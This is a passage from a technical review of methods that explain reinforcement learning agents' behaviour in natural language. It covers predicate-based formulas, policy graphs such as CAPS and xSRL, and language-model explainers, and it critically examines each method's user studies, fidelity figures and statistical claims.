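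The experiment also suggests that text can contain notation. Gkatzia and colleagues wrote two programs, one that followed World Meteorological Organization guidelines, under which "likely" means a probability of 0.70 to 0.89, and one that imitated television forecasters. *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a longer article on the same game, reports that native English speakers scored significantly higher than other players with the official wording, but not with the forecasters' wording. An ordinary word with an official definition is a form of notation, and an explainer that tells people an agent will "probably" stop has the same problem.

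In the forecasters' style, a 30% chance of rain becomes "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which is easy to read partly because it omits the probability. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) argues that good explanations should highlight where uncertainty affects a system's output. By that standard, a forecast that included the 30% would be better, even though it would be harder to read.

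The forecasts described data and did not explain why a program did something. The study suggests that people can act on short texts at least as well as on graphs, and this may hold for a sentence about what an agent is likely to do. It doesn't show that a reader would understand the agent's reasons. It also isn't direct evidence about effort, because the analysis covers winnings and confidence rather than reading time. It doesn't support the claim about trust that Zhang and colleagues cite it for, because Gkatzia and colleagues did not measure trust. The closest thing they measured was players' confidence in their own choices, which was lowest with text alone.

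### What the argument supports

The four premises do not compare language with other formats, so they cannot show that language requires the least effort from the user. They do suggest that a person can read a sentence with little effort if it is short, addresses the contrast they have in mind and leaves out most other information.

A sentence can be easy to read whether or not it is accurate. Reiter lists accuracy and ease of comprehension as separate requirements, and Admoni warns that fluent explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. Miller points out that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation might serve the explainer better than the true cause. When the passenger is already aboard and bound for Y, the taxi's best move from the square above Y is also south. The explanation "It is going south to pick up the passenger" would then be false but just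 as easy to read.

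## Explanations assembled from predefined conditions

An explanation is less likely to contain a false reason if a program builds it from a record of what the agent did. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents such a program for robots that work alongside people. The program uses only the record of which actions follow which states, so it can describe hand-written control code as well as a neural network. A co-worker can ask about the robot's policy in general or about a particular situation.

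To answer a question such as "When do you go south?", the method takes four steps:

1. A designer names the predicates and writes a test for each one that returns true or false for any state.
2. The program finds the states in which the agent takes the action and runs every test on them.
3. It reduces the results to a short Boolean formula, which joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not".
4. It puts the designer's wording for each condition into a sentence template.

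Every word of the answer comes from the designer or the template, so the program can't bring in a condition that nobody defined.

### Four conditions for the taxi

Suppose the designer of the taxi names four predicates: the passenger is aboard, the passenger is to the south, the destination is to the south, and there is a wall to the south. Each is true or false, which gives 16 combinations. On the original map the only wall to the south of any square is the bottom edge, so suppose too that someone has added a few horizontal walls. The taxi moves south in exactly 4 of the 16 combinations:

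| Aboard | Passenger to the south | Destination to the south | Wall to the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

(The last row could not occur in the real task, since a passenger who is aboard is not also to the south. It is here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The program looks for pairs of rows that differ in a single answer. The top two rows differ only in the destination, so the destination doesn't matter there, and the rows merge into "not aboard, passenger south, no wall". The bottom two merge in the same way into "aboard, destination south, no wall". The second and fourth rows would also merge, into "passenger south, destination south, no wall", but the program drops that clause because the other two already cover both rows. What remains is

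$$(\neg\text{aboard} \wedge \text{passenger south} \wedge \neg\text{wall}) \vee (\text{aboard} \wedge \text{destination south} \wedge \neg\text{wall})$$

and the template turns it into "I go south when the passenger is not aboard, the passenger is to the south and there is no wall to the south, or when the passenger is aboard, the destination is to the south and there is no wall to the south." The merging procedure is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for simplifying Boolean functions.

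The sentence is correct, but a person would say that the taxi goes south when its next stop is to the south and nothing is in the way. The program can't produce that sentence because "next stop" isn't on the designer's list of predicates. If it were, two conditions would have been enough. The length of the sentence therefore depends largely on which predicates the designer chooses before the program runs.

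### Too many clauses, or none

Some policies have no short formula at all. Two rows merge only if they differ in one answer. Imagine an agent that takes an action whenever an odd number of its n predicates are true. Changing any one answer turns an odd count into an even one, so no two of the rows can merge. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations have an odd count, and each needs its own clause:

$$\text{number of clauses} = 2^{n-1}$$

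With 4 predicates that makes 8 clauses, and with 10 it makes 512, each of which mentions all 10 predicates.

No sensible taxi agent would follow such a rule, so this is a worst case, but formulas for trained agents can be long too. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, ran Hayes and Shah's method on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, using only a "low" and a "high" level for each feature of the state. The explanations averaged 56.9 clauses. Lage and colleagues measured a rate of about a second per line for much shorter lists. At that rate, an explanation of average length would take roughly a minute to read, which seems optimistic for 57 alternatives.

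The computation also grows quickly with the number of predicates, n. Terra and colleagues estimate it at about 3ⁿ/n, which is about 20 for 4 predicates, 5,900 for 10 and 174 million for 20.

In other cases the method produces no explanation, as Terra and colleagues found with two standard test problems, CartPole (a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright) and MountainCar (a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed). The reason is easiest to see in MountainCar, whose state has two features, position and velocity, with two levels each and therefore only four possible combinations. If all four appear among the states in which the car accelerates left, the formula for "When do you accelerate left?" reduces to "always", which gives the user no condition to look for.

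### CAPS: a graph with English labels

CAPS avoids these problems by giving up the exact formula. It describes groups of similar states in English and draws them as a graph, with arrows showing where the agent's actions lead. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version that also answers "why not?" questions.

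CAPS starts with at most 500 steps from the agent's trajectories. To find groups, it scatters artificial points evenly among the real states and trains a decision tree to tell the two kinds apart. The leaves of the tree mark off regions where real states cluster together. A deeper tree gives more and smaller groups, and CAPS picks the depth l that minimises

$$V(l) + H(l) + \lambda N(l)$$

V is the squared error between the average value of each group's states and the value that the graph's arrows imply. H is the average entropy of the agent's actions within a group, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. N is the number of groups, and λ is the penalty for each one. The last term crudely accounts for the reader's effort, since adding a group is justified only if it improves the graph's accuracy by at least λ.

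CAPS includes a predicate in a group's label if it is true in more than a set share of the group's states, whereas Hayes and Shah's method requires it to be true in all of them. Liu and colleagues compare the two on groups of CartPole states. The threshold makes the labels longer, but only some of the added words are informative. For one group, the older method produced no explanation, while the CAPS label stated that the pole was standing up and that the "cart is either moving left or right", which rules out only a stationary cart. For another, the older method gave only "Cart is moving left", and CAPS correctly added where the cart was and how the pole was leaning.

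It also hides exceptions. If the threshold were 80% and the passenger were aboard in nine of a group's ten states, the label would read "the passenger is aboard", and a reader could not tell that the passenger was absent in the tenth.

Someone also has to group predicates that can't be true together, such as "moving left" and "moving right". CAPS joins predicates in the same group with "or". It joins other predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" otherwise.

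Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 online workers, using the task in which a car has to rock back and forth. Each worker saw a still image of the car and tried to find the matching group in a graph. Everyone learned which group was correct before predicting the car's next action.

| What people saw | People | Right group | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
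| A graph without labels | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| A graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| The CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

(The abstract of the paper gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, where the table has 70% and 16%.)

The car has only three actions, so guessing would have scored about 33%. People without a graph scored 3%, presumably because nearly all of them expected the car to drive straight at the flag. Given that misconception, 87% is a large gain. The English labels probably account for much of it, since people with the unlabelled graph could hardly ever find the right group. But the three graphs also group the states differently, and nobody saw the CAPS graph without its labels.

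The study is less useful as a measure of user effort. People with CAPS took 114 seconds on average, but a countdown timer kept them on the two questions for at least 90. They also didn't write any predicates. The researchers supplied ten, five for the car's position and five for its speed and direction. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on the next action was 89% among people who found the right group by themselves, and argue that real users would resemble this subset because they would have helped define the labels. That may be so, but then the time they spent defining the labels should count as user effort.

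CAPS answers "why not?" questions by experimenting on the agent. It marks some groups as critical, meaning that the choice of action matters there. It then forces the agent to take a different action in such a group, lets the policy continue from there, and reports how many steps the task takes and how likely the agent is to fail. For the taxi, this would produce the answer that going north adds two steps.

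CAPS is less reliable at picking out the critical groups. For a policy that assigns probabilities to its actions, it flags the 10% of groups where those probabilities are most concentrated, so even an agent whose choices never mattered much would have critical states. For other policies, it uses the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. On the square above Y, that gap is 13 − 3 = 10, all from the penalty for a wrong pickup or drop-off. Because a wrong pickup or drop-off is always available, a perfect taxi has a gap of exactly 10 in every state, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

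About 50 students tried these questions in a second study. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident that they understood the agent, but the tables show 47.7% for the car and 29.4% for a simple grid world. Nearly a fifth became less confident in each case.

### xSRL: adding reward and risk

A CAPS graph shows what the agent does in each group of states but not what it stands to gain or lose there. Shefin and colleagues add two estimates to every box. They train two networks on a finished agent, without needing access to its internals. One estimates the future reward for an action, which is an ordinary Q-value. The other estimates the risk in the same way, by adding up the expected costs of breaking safety constraints instead of the rewards:

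$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = E\{\,c_t + \gamma c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\}$$

Here c is the cost of a violation and γ is the discount factor. Each box in the graph shows the two values averaged over its states.

Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk passes a threshold. For these agents, xSRL labels each arrow "task decision" or "safety decision", depending on which policy chose most of the actions. These labels are closer to a reason than anything in CAPS, because an operator who reads "safety decision" learns why the agent left the direct route, though not what danger it was avoiding.

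Developers can also use the risk estimates to look for weak points. They force the agent to take harmful actions in the riskiest states, draw a second graph, and compare it with the first. In one test, an attack in half of those states cut the agent's safety score by about 72%. Shefin and colleagues then had a safety policy override the risky actions, which made the agent much safer without retraining.

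### What 270 people understood

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people for their user study and divided them among nine conditions, which paired each of three kinds of explanation with each of three safety methods. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They did this once for an agent under attack with no protection and once for an agent with a safety method.

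| Explanation | Unsafe agents | Safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk values for single states | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| CAPS graph | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.37% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues predicted that their combined graph would beat the alternatives for both kinds of agent, and they regard this as confirmed. But it tied with CAPS for unsafe agents and led by 3.7 percentage points for safe ones. With 90 people per kind of explanation answering three questions each, that lead is 209 correct answers out of 270 against 199, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The graphs' lead of 33 correct answers over single-state values for unsafe agents is more convincing.

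The figures for individual safety methods probably contain a misprint. CAPS scores 80%, 40.2% and 73.3% for the three methods, which average about 64.5%, but the reported average is 73.7%. The second score would have to be about 67.8% to give that average. Quoting the 40.2% would make xSRL look far better than CAPS for the second method's agent.

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. Averaged over the three safety methods, 84% chose correctly with CAPS, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the single-state values. But all participants had watched videos of the agent failing under attack without protection and succeeding with it. No group saw the videos without an explanation, so the study didn't measure how much of the success came from the graphs.

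### How well the graph matches the agent

Shefin and colleagues measured fidelity by running the agents for about 2,000 steps and comparing the graph with what happened. The graph's prediction matched the agent's actual action 63.4% of the time without an attack and 42.8% of the time under attack. For the three agents with safety methods, the figures were 34.25%, 31.7% and 32.4%. Participants seemed to understand these three agents best, but the graph was wrong about their next action about two times out of three, so a person could read it correctly and still be misinformed.

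The risk estimates were not much better. The paper's introduction claims an error of less than 33.5%, "even under adversarial attacks", but the errors in the results table range from 33.2% to 62.8%, and only one of the five agents has an error below 33.5%. The unprotected agent under attack has an error of 43.1%.

The format is also odd, because Shefin and colleagues prefer natural language but deliver a diagram. Only the labels are in English, and the rest is arrows, probabilities and two kinds of Q-value. They chose a graph because it shows how states, actions and outcomes depend on each other. That is a good reason, but it also casts doubt on whether natural language should be the default.

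The requirement of minimal effort may come from the CAPS paper, which shares three authors with xSRL. Liu and colleagues want natural-language explanations "with as minimal user intervention as possible". "Intervention" suggests the work of setting up an explainer rather than reading the result.

### A language model that only reads the question

Terra and colleagues return to full-sentence explanations and add a language model to interpret the user's questions. The user types a question in any wording, and the model translates it into a database query that selects the relevant states from the agent's record. Ordinary code then converts each feature to a level such as "low" or "medium", groups similar states, drops the rarest combinations in each group, and keeps the features on which the remaining combinations agree. It uses a template to turn the result into a written answer.

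One of their agents tilts the antennas of mobile phone base stations. When a user asks when it will tilt an antenna upward, the answer is a list of alternative conditions. The first begins "Interference is below Medium and SINR is between Low to Medium" and includes three more measurements. (SINR is a measure of signal quality.) This alternative covers 19.31% of cases and the next one 4.22%. Flexible questions make the system easier to approach, but the answer still takes work to read.

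The researchers also tried having language models write the answers from the filtered data. The three models they tested left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest, so they kept the template. A model that only translates the question can still mistranslate it, and the user would then get an accurate description of the wrong states.

The most useful part of this work is its method for testing the explanations. Terra and colleagues turn each explanation back into rules that assign an action to each condition. Where one condition appears under several actions, they use the action that the agent took most often, and for a state that fits no condition, they use the nearest one. They can then count how often the rules give the same action as the agent, and use the rules to control the task in the agent's place.

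On MountainCar, with five levels per feature, the rules matched 91.6% of the agent's actions and reached the goal in some episodes. On the antenna task, one version earned about 2% less reward than the agent. But on CartPole, rules that matched 73.2% of the actions earned only 17.4% of the highest reward for that task. A few badly timed mistakes can drop the pole, so a fidelity score that counts every step equally can make an explanation look much better than it is.

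For the spacecraft, the new method's explanation was shorter than Hayes and Shah's, at 24.4 clauses rather than 56.9, but its share of matching actions was slightly lower, at 41.4% rather than 42.8%. With either explanation, someone who relied on the text would be wrong about the spacecraft's next action more than half the time.

Completeness did not help fidelity either. Averaged over all the tasks, summaries that kept every recorded combination matched 63.1% of actions, against 67.4% for those that kept the most common 70%. A more detailed vocabulary, with six levels per feature instead of two, raised the match from 74.7% to 79.8% but lengthened the average explanation from 14.8 clauses to 21.3.

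### Who names the conditions

The designer writes the predicates in Hayes and Shah's method, and the user writes them in CAPS. Both have to know in advance which facts matter to the agent, which is part of what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

In the taxi example, a missing predicate can give the user identical conditions for opposite actions. The taxi is again on the square above Y, and the passenger is waiting at Y to go to R. The passenger is not aboard and is to the south, the destination is not to the south, and there is no wall to the south. The best move is south. If the taxi is one square further east, these four conditions stay the same, but a wall stands between the taxi and the passenger's column, and the best move is north. The same combination of conditions therefore appears in the lists for both "south" and "north".

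The problem is different in CAPS, because CAPS groups states before naming them. The arrows between groups can still be right, but two groups with different arrows may have the same label.

When a contradiction of this kind appears, the designer can at least see that something is wrong. Terra and colleagues count the conditions that appear under more than one action, and one of their procedures adjusts the thresholds to reduce that number. In the taxi's case, a designer could add the predicate "a wall separates the taxi from the passenger", which would double the number of combinations to 32 and probably lengthen the sentence. But no contradiction appears if the missing fact never varied in the record. If every recorded trip took place in dry weather, a taxi that brakes badly in the rain would get the same description as one that doesn't.

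Software can also choose the predicates. For each feature, Terra and colleagues train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, and use the tree's split values as the boundaries between levels. For the spacecraft, the resulting explanations matched 49.0% of actions, compared with 33.8% when the boundary was the median.

This saves the user the work of writing predicates, but the words may not mean what the user thinks. In an example from Terra and colleagues, an expert calls SINR high above 13 decibels, while the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10. If the software uses 10, an engineer who reads "SINR is High" will picture a stronger signal than the one the agent responded to. The problem is worse for features that aren't quantities. If a program stores the passenger's location as a number from 0 to 4, with 4 for a passenger in the taxi, an automatic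 explanation might be that the taxi goes north when "passenger location is High".

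## Explanations written by language models

A template can only produce phrases that its designer wrote. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can generate new phrases, so it could describe the taxi as heading for its "next stop" even if nobody had listed that phrase. It can also produce statements that aren't true of the agent. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the evidence given to the model does not support it. How much a reader can learn about the agent from an explanation therefore depends on what evidence about the agent the model receives.

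### Sentences modelled on human players

In an early method, *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) trained a network to produce the kind of remark a person might make while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog must get past cars and cross a river on floating logs. The network received very little evidence about the agent it was explaining. They define rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They point out that people don't always know why they did something and may make up a plausible reason when pressed, but that others still accept such reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind.

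Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to moves, producing 225 pairs. To test a network, the researchers needed to know which remark was right for any given move, so they used the pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar remarks for every possible move. They trained the network on the grammar's sentences rather than directly on the players' remarks.

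The network was small and of a type common in machine translation. It took the map before a move, the move and the map afterward as input, and produced a sentence. On moves held back for testing, the sentence matched the correct rule in the grammar between 68.7% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored about 17% to 20%.

These scores show that the sentences suit the situation, but not that the agent moved for the reason given. The network's input contains nothing about the policy, so two agents that make the same move in the same position get the same explanation, even if one moves at random. The explanation describes why a person might have made the move. For example, a network trained on taxi drivers' remarks might produce "I'm going to fetch the passenger" whenever a taxi drove south toward someone waiting, even if the taxi was faulty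 and always went south from that square.

Ehsan and colleagues write that rationalizations need not reflect how the agent really decides, and that users who need more accuracy may need other explanations as well. In their second experiment, which measured satisfaction, they asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch food. The three robots behaved identically, so any difference in satisfaction could only come from the wording. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationalizing robot than with either of the others, and one said of it, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot".

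### A decision tree in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues use a large language model and give it evidence drawn from the agent's own behaviour. Their method has three steps:

1. The software trains a decision tree to imitate the policy. Because the tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the agent rarely visits, the training runs in rounds. After each round, the software adds states that the tree reached to the training data, along with what the agent would have done there.
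2. For the state that needs explaining, the software lists the tests on the way down the tree, as PolicyExplainer does. A template turns the tests into statements such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble".
3. The language model receives these statements and the agent's action, together with a description of the task and three worked examples. It then writes the explanation.

In one worked example from the simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2). The path through the decision tree has 32 statements, and 18 of them only rule out a room as the location of the engineer or the medic. Two others show that there is rubble in rooms (2, 2) and (3, 4). The human expert who wrote the explanation picked the rubble in room (2, 2) and concluded that the engineer might be on its way to remove it. The language model has to do the same with a new list, choosing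 one or two facts out of dozens to keep the explanation short and proposing a purpose. The purpose is an inference, because the tree contains no tests about purpose.

The prompt also describes the listed features to the language model as the ones the agent used to choose its action, but they are actually the ones the tree used. The tree matched the policy on 83% to 100% of actions in the search-and-rescue task, 78% in Pacman, and 75% in a grid task where the agent has to reach a red ball. When they differ, the software gives no explanation. This is a sensible precaution, but in Pacman it could leave about a fifth of the agent's actions unexplained. Those actions break the pattern the tree has learned, so they may be the ones a user most wants to ask about.

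### When an action fits two strategies

The researchers needed to know the true reason for each action in order to score the explanations, so they used agents that followed hand-written rules instead of policies learned by reinforcement learning. Agents following the "Search" rules explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone. Those following "Rescue" dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and those following "Fixed" ignored both and followed a set route.

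In some states, Search and Rescue lead to the same action now but different actions on the next step. GPT-4 wrote explanations for these ambiguous states using the tree's path, sample states with the agent's actions, or no record of the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and action. It then used each explanation to predict the agent's next action. An expert scored 20 explanations of each kind by hand for each set of rules.

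| Evidence in the prompt | Right strategy, Rescue agents | Right strategy, Search agents | Right destination, Search agents | Right next action, Search agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree's path | 90% | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Sample states and actions | 60% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| No record of behaviour | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Without the path, GPT-4 described the Search agents as if they were following the Rescue strategy, which most people would expect in a rescue task. An explainer that falls back on the expected strategy will be wrong about agents that behave unexpectedly, whose behaviour people most need explained.

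The path helped less with details. GPT-4 named the Search agents' strategy correctly in 18 of 20 cases but their destination in only 7.

The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of the path. GPT-4 received the path as English statements but the samples as rows of zeros and ones, which the researchers used to save space. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of this work, reports that only five samples fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Newer models accept far more text, and more samples in plain English might have narrowed the gap.

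The prompt also gave GPT-4 three worked examples, one each for Search, Rescue and Fixed, which were all the possible answers. A developer who doesn't know what an agent is doing couldn't supply such examples. All three kinds of prompt included them, so they don't explain the gap between the prompts.

With the Fixed agents, GPT-4 identified 80% of strategies from the path and 5% from the samples. But it predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time from the samples and only 40% from the path. The samples showed an agent moving north and south, and GPT-4 could continue that pattern without identifying the reason for it. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation behind it is correct.

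Zhang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, rank explanations in three tasks against a correct answer. They write that path-based explanations ranked highest in every task and with every language model. But in their results for GPT-4 explaining Pacman's moves, explanations written without any record of behaviour ranked as the most correct in 40% of samples, and path-based ones in 32%.

### What 29 participants could predict

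In a study using the same search-and-rescue task, 29 people, mostly university students, watched an animation of an agent without knowing its strategy and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed wrong, and predicted again. The language model wrote some of the explanations from the tree's path and others from sample states. The rest were either a bare list of the tests on the path or text written by a human expert.

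The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer in two conditions. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people were right 30% of the time in one condition, an odds ratio of 4.01 would mean they were right about 63% of the time in the other, and an odds ratio of 14.15 would mean about 86%.

The path-based explanations led to significantly better predictions in all three comparisons, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which odds ratio belongs to which comparison. The 95% intervals in this table follow from the paper's standard errors.

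| Odds ratio in favour of path-based text | Approximate 95% interval | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | 6 to 33 | Sample-based text | No explanation |
| 18.14 | 5 to 61 | Bare path | Sample-based text |
| 4.01 | 1.5 to 11 | No explanation | Bare path |

The discrepancy between the main text and the appendix affects whether a poor explanation is worse than none. If the main text is right, reading the bare path made people's predictions worse than having no explanation, because the path-based explanations had a bigger advantage over the bare path than over no explanation. If the appendix is right, reading the bare path improved their predictions.

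The appendix seems more likely to be right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind of explanation, and a comparison that uses more answers should usually have a smaller standard error. The odds ratio of 14.15 has the smallest standard error, and the appendix lists it for the comparison with no explanation. Sample-based text does worse than no explanation in both versions, but in the appendix's version the difference between 18.14 and 14.15 is tiny compared with the width of the intervals.

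A study of this size can detect a large effect, and the path-based explanations probably helped much more than no explanation. But the study is too small to measure that benefit precisely or to show that two kinds of explanation are equally good. Zhang and colleagues write that their explanations performed "on par" with the human expert's, because a statistical test found no significant difference. The test used only the 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't. Its p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

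### Preferences and unnoticed errors

Participants also compared explanations in pairs and chose the more helpful one. They clearly preferred the path-based text to the bare path. They preferred the human expert's text to the path-based text, even though the two had led to similar predictions. They had no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based text, although the path-based text had led to far better predictions.

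In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy. They still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent.

Earlier versions had more favourable results. In the first, 32 participants did not prefer the human expert's explanations to the generated ones. In the later 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues found that participants significantly preferred path-based to sample-based text. Neither result held in the 2025 study. The introduction to the 2025 paper still says that laypeople prefer the method's explanations to those of the baseline methods, but participants preferred them only to the bare path, not to sample-based text.

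The same participants marked statements they thought were wrong, and their marks had no significant association with actual hallucinations (odds ratio 1.62, 95% interval roughly 0.26 to 10). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations and that designers have to prevent them at the source. The advice is sound, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion, because such a wide interval is compatible with people being either useless or quite good at spotting errors.

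Actual hallucinations had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the next move either. An explanation can get a detail wrong, such as which rooms the agents have explored, and still indicate the right next move, but that doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the detail.

### Summaries of a whole policy

The tree's path explains one action. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, use a language model to describe a policy as a whole. Their software, SySLLM, works in four steps:

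1. The agent plays a number of episodes, which are complete attempts at its task.
2. At every step, one captioner turns what the agent observes into a sentence, and another does the same for its action. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, a caption might state what the player is carrying and that a zombie is ahead. The software records the captions with the reward so far.
3. The language model reads the log, a description of the environment and instructions for writing a summary, and writes ten separate summaries.
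4. The software selects one of the ten.

To choose a summary, the software uses another model to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then averages the ten lists and ranks the summaries by how close they are to the average. It picks the fifth closest, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the most distant ones too specific. This is a reasonable way to find a typical summary, but it doesn't check any summary against the log, so a mistake that appears in all ten will also be in the selected one.

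Admoni and colleagues used 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks. They used only five in Crafter because the logs were too long for the context window, and the model summarised each episode separately before combining the results. Most of these agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning, unlike the agents in the search-and-rescue tests.

Some of the summaries describe patterns that would be hard to express with ready-made predicates. One agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a three-by-three area. According to its summary, it followed the wall on its right.

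Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning evaluated the generated summaries. Each watched about two minutes of video of an agent and wrote their own summary of its behaviour. The researchers split the summaries into separate points and calculated two scores. Recall is the share of the student's points that also appear in the generated summary. Precision is the share of the generated summary's points that the student accepted. A partial match counted as half a point in both. Across eight agents, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839.

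At a precision of 0.839, about two points in a 13-point summary are incorrect. The researchers call hallucinations rare and give one example, from the summary of an agent that crosses a grid with walls. All the experts rejected the claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The captions described what was visible around the agent at every step, and the language model may have turned mentions of walls into something the agent did.

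Precision also depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the experts have seen. An expert who has seen two minutes of video may reject a true statement about another episode, or accept a false one that fits the video. One of the Crafter agents chose every action at random, with no strategy and no ability to learn. Its summary attributes the agent's repeated failures to a "lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". Yet this summary had the highest mean precision of the eight. Many of its points were accurate, for example that the agent kept trying to craft things without the materials. The experts' scores show that the summary described the behaviour well, but not that it identified the cause.

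The language model wrote a better summary of a second random agent, in the task with the key and the door. The summary described the agent's behaviour as unstructured and included the fact that the agent picked up keys and dropped them without using them. In a separate study, the researchers compared summaries with video clips, and most of the 200 participants preferred the text.

It is unclear how well language models can work out a policy from a log. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) tested whether they can infer how an agent makes decisions from its history of interactions alone. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models struggled in those tests without further training or built-in assumptions. This is consistent with the results for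 SySLLM, because summarising what an agent did is easier than reconstructing its policy, but a reader may mistake the summary for the policy. Both results come from older models, and newer ones may do better.

### Rewording the output of other tools

A language model can also work from the output of an existing explanation tool. Belouadah and colleagues start with feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each feature of the state contributed to the agent's choice. They calculate these from the policy network itself, so the attributions reflect the agent's actual decision more closely than a tree trained to imitate the agent does. The language model receives the state, the action, the attributions and a description of how the environment works, and explains the action in a few sentences.

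The language model has to add a lot that the attributions leave out. For the taxi above Y, they might show that the passenger's location mattered most for going south, but not that the taxi goes south because the passenger is waiting there. In CartPole, they might show that the pole's angle mattered most for a push to the right. A reader also needs to know how a push affects a leaning pole, and the model has to get that from the prompt or from its training.

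Belouadah and colleagues compared three ways of producing the text for CartPole and for an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft:

- The model reasons step by step and writes the explanation in one pass. This often led to reasoning errors.
- The model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it several times. A search procedure keeps working on the most promising versions and returns the one with the highest score.
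- The researchers train the model further on example explanations, after which it writes each explanation in one pass.

They scored the explanations for soundness, meaning logical consistency, and for agreement with the attributions. They call this agreement fidelity, although it compares the explanation with another explanation rather than with what the agent does. For larger models, repeated rewriting raised soundness by an average of 23% and agreement by 17%. For smaller models, further training raised soundness by 58% and agreement by 52%.

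In the rewriting method, a language model scores each version and awards up to two extra points for fluent writing. This makes the text easier to read, but the search could choose a smoother explanation over a slightly more accurate one. The researchers also tested a language model as a judge, and its scores agreed well with those of human evaluators. Both the model and the humans compared the text with the attributions, so an explanation that repeated a misleading attribution would still score well.

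Belouadah and colleagues describe another system, which splits an agent's reward into parts and has a language model explain what each part contributed. In the taxi example, it might separate the penalty for each step from the penalty for a wrong pickup.

### Answering questions in dialogue

All of these methods stop after producing a text, but a user who finds it unclear may want to ask follow-up questions. In the first version of the decision-path method, Zhang and colleagues let participants question the language model in a chat window, which helped mainly when the agent did something unexpected. This result is based on only twenty ratings from five people, but it is plausible because people rarely need to ask about behavior that makes sense to them.

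A bigger concern is that the language model bases its chat answers on the decision path for the original state and on the explanation it has already written. If a user asks what the engineer would have done had there been no rubble in the next room, that path may not contain the answer, because the changed state could follow a different branch of the tree. The model can still write a confident reply. To find out what the agent would do, the software would have to run the policy on the changed state.

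*TalkToAgent* (Kim et al., 2025) uses several language-model agents to match a user's question to a suitable explanation tool and turn the tool's output into an answer in text and graphics. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a standard control problem with four connected water tanks. They report that it matched questions to tools accurately and generated counterfactual explanations with fewer failures.

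*TalkToAgent* still relies on the user to specify the alternative action, behaviour or policy they are asking about. It can't yet work out which alternative to test when the user asks what would happen if the agent optimised only one part of its reward. Kim and colleagues leave that to future work. An engineer who runs the tanks may well be able to name a specific alternative, but a layperson may only be able to name the result they wanted.

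Some newer systems have the language model propose the alternatives. In a driving simulator, for example, the model can rerun a scene without another car, then use the result to choose further tests before it writes an explanation. The results come from simulated events, but the model still chooses the tests, so it can miss the one that would have revealed the cause.

### What the designer has to supply

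All of these methods still require work from the designer, who mostly supplies captions, examples and instructions instead of the list of conditions that predicate-based methods need.

| Method | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | Recorded remarks from players, a grammar based on them, and a network trained for that game |
| Zhang and colleagues | Records of the agent's behaviour, named features, templates for the tests, a description of the task and three worked examples |
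| Admoni and colleagues | Captioners for observations and actions, logged episodes and a description of the environment |
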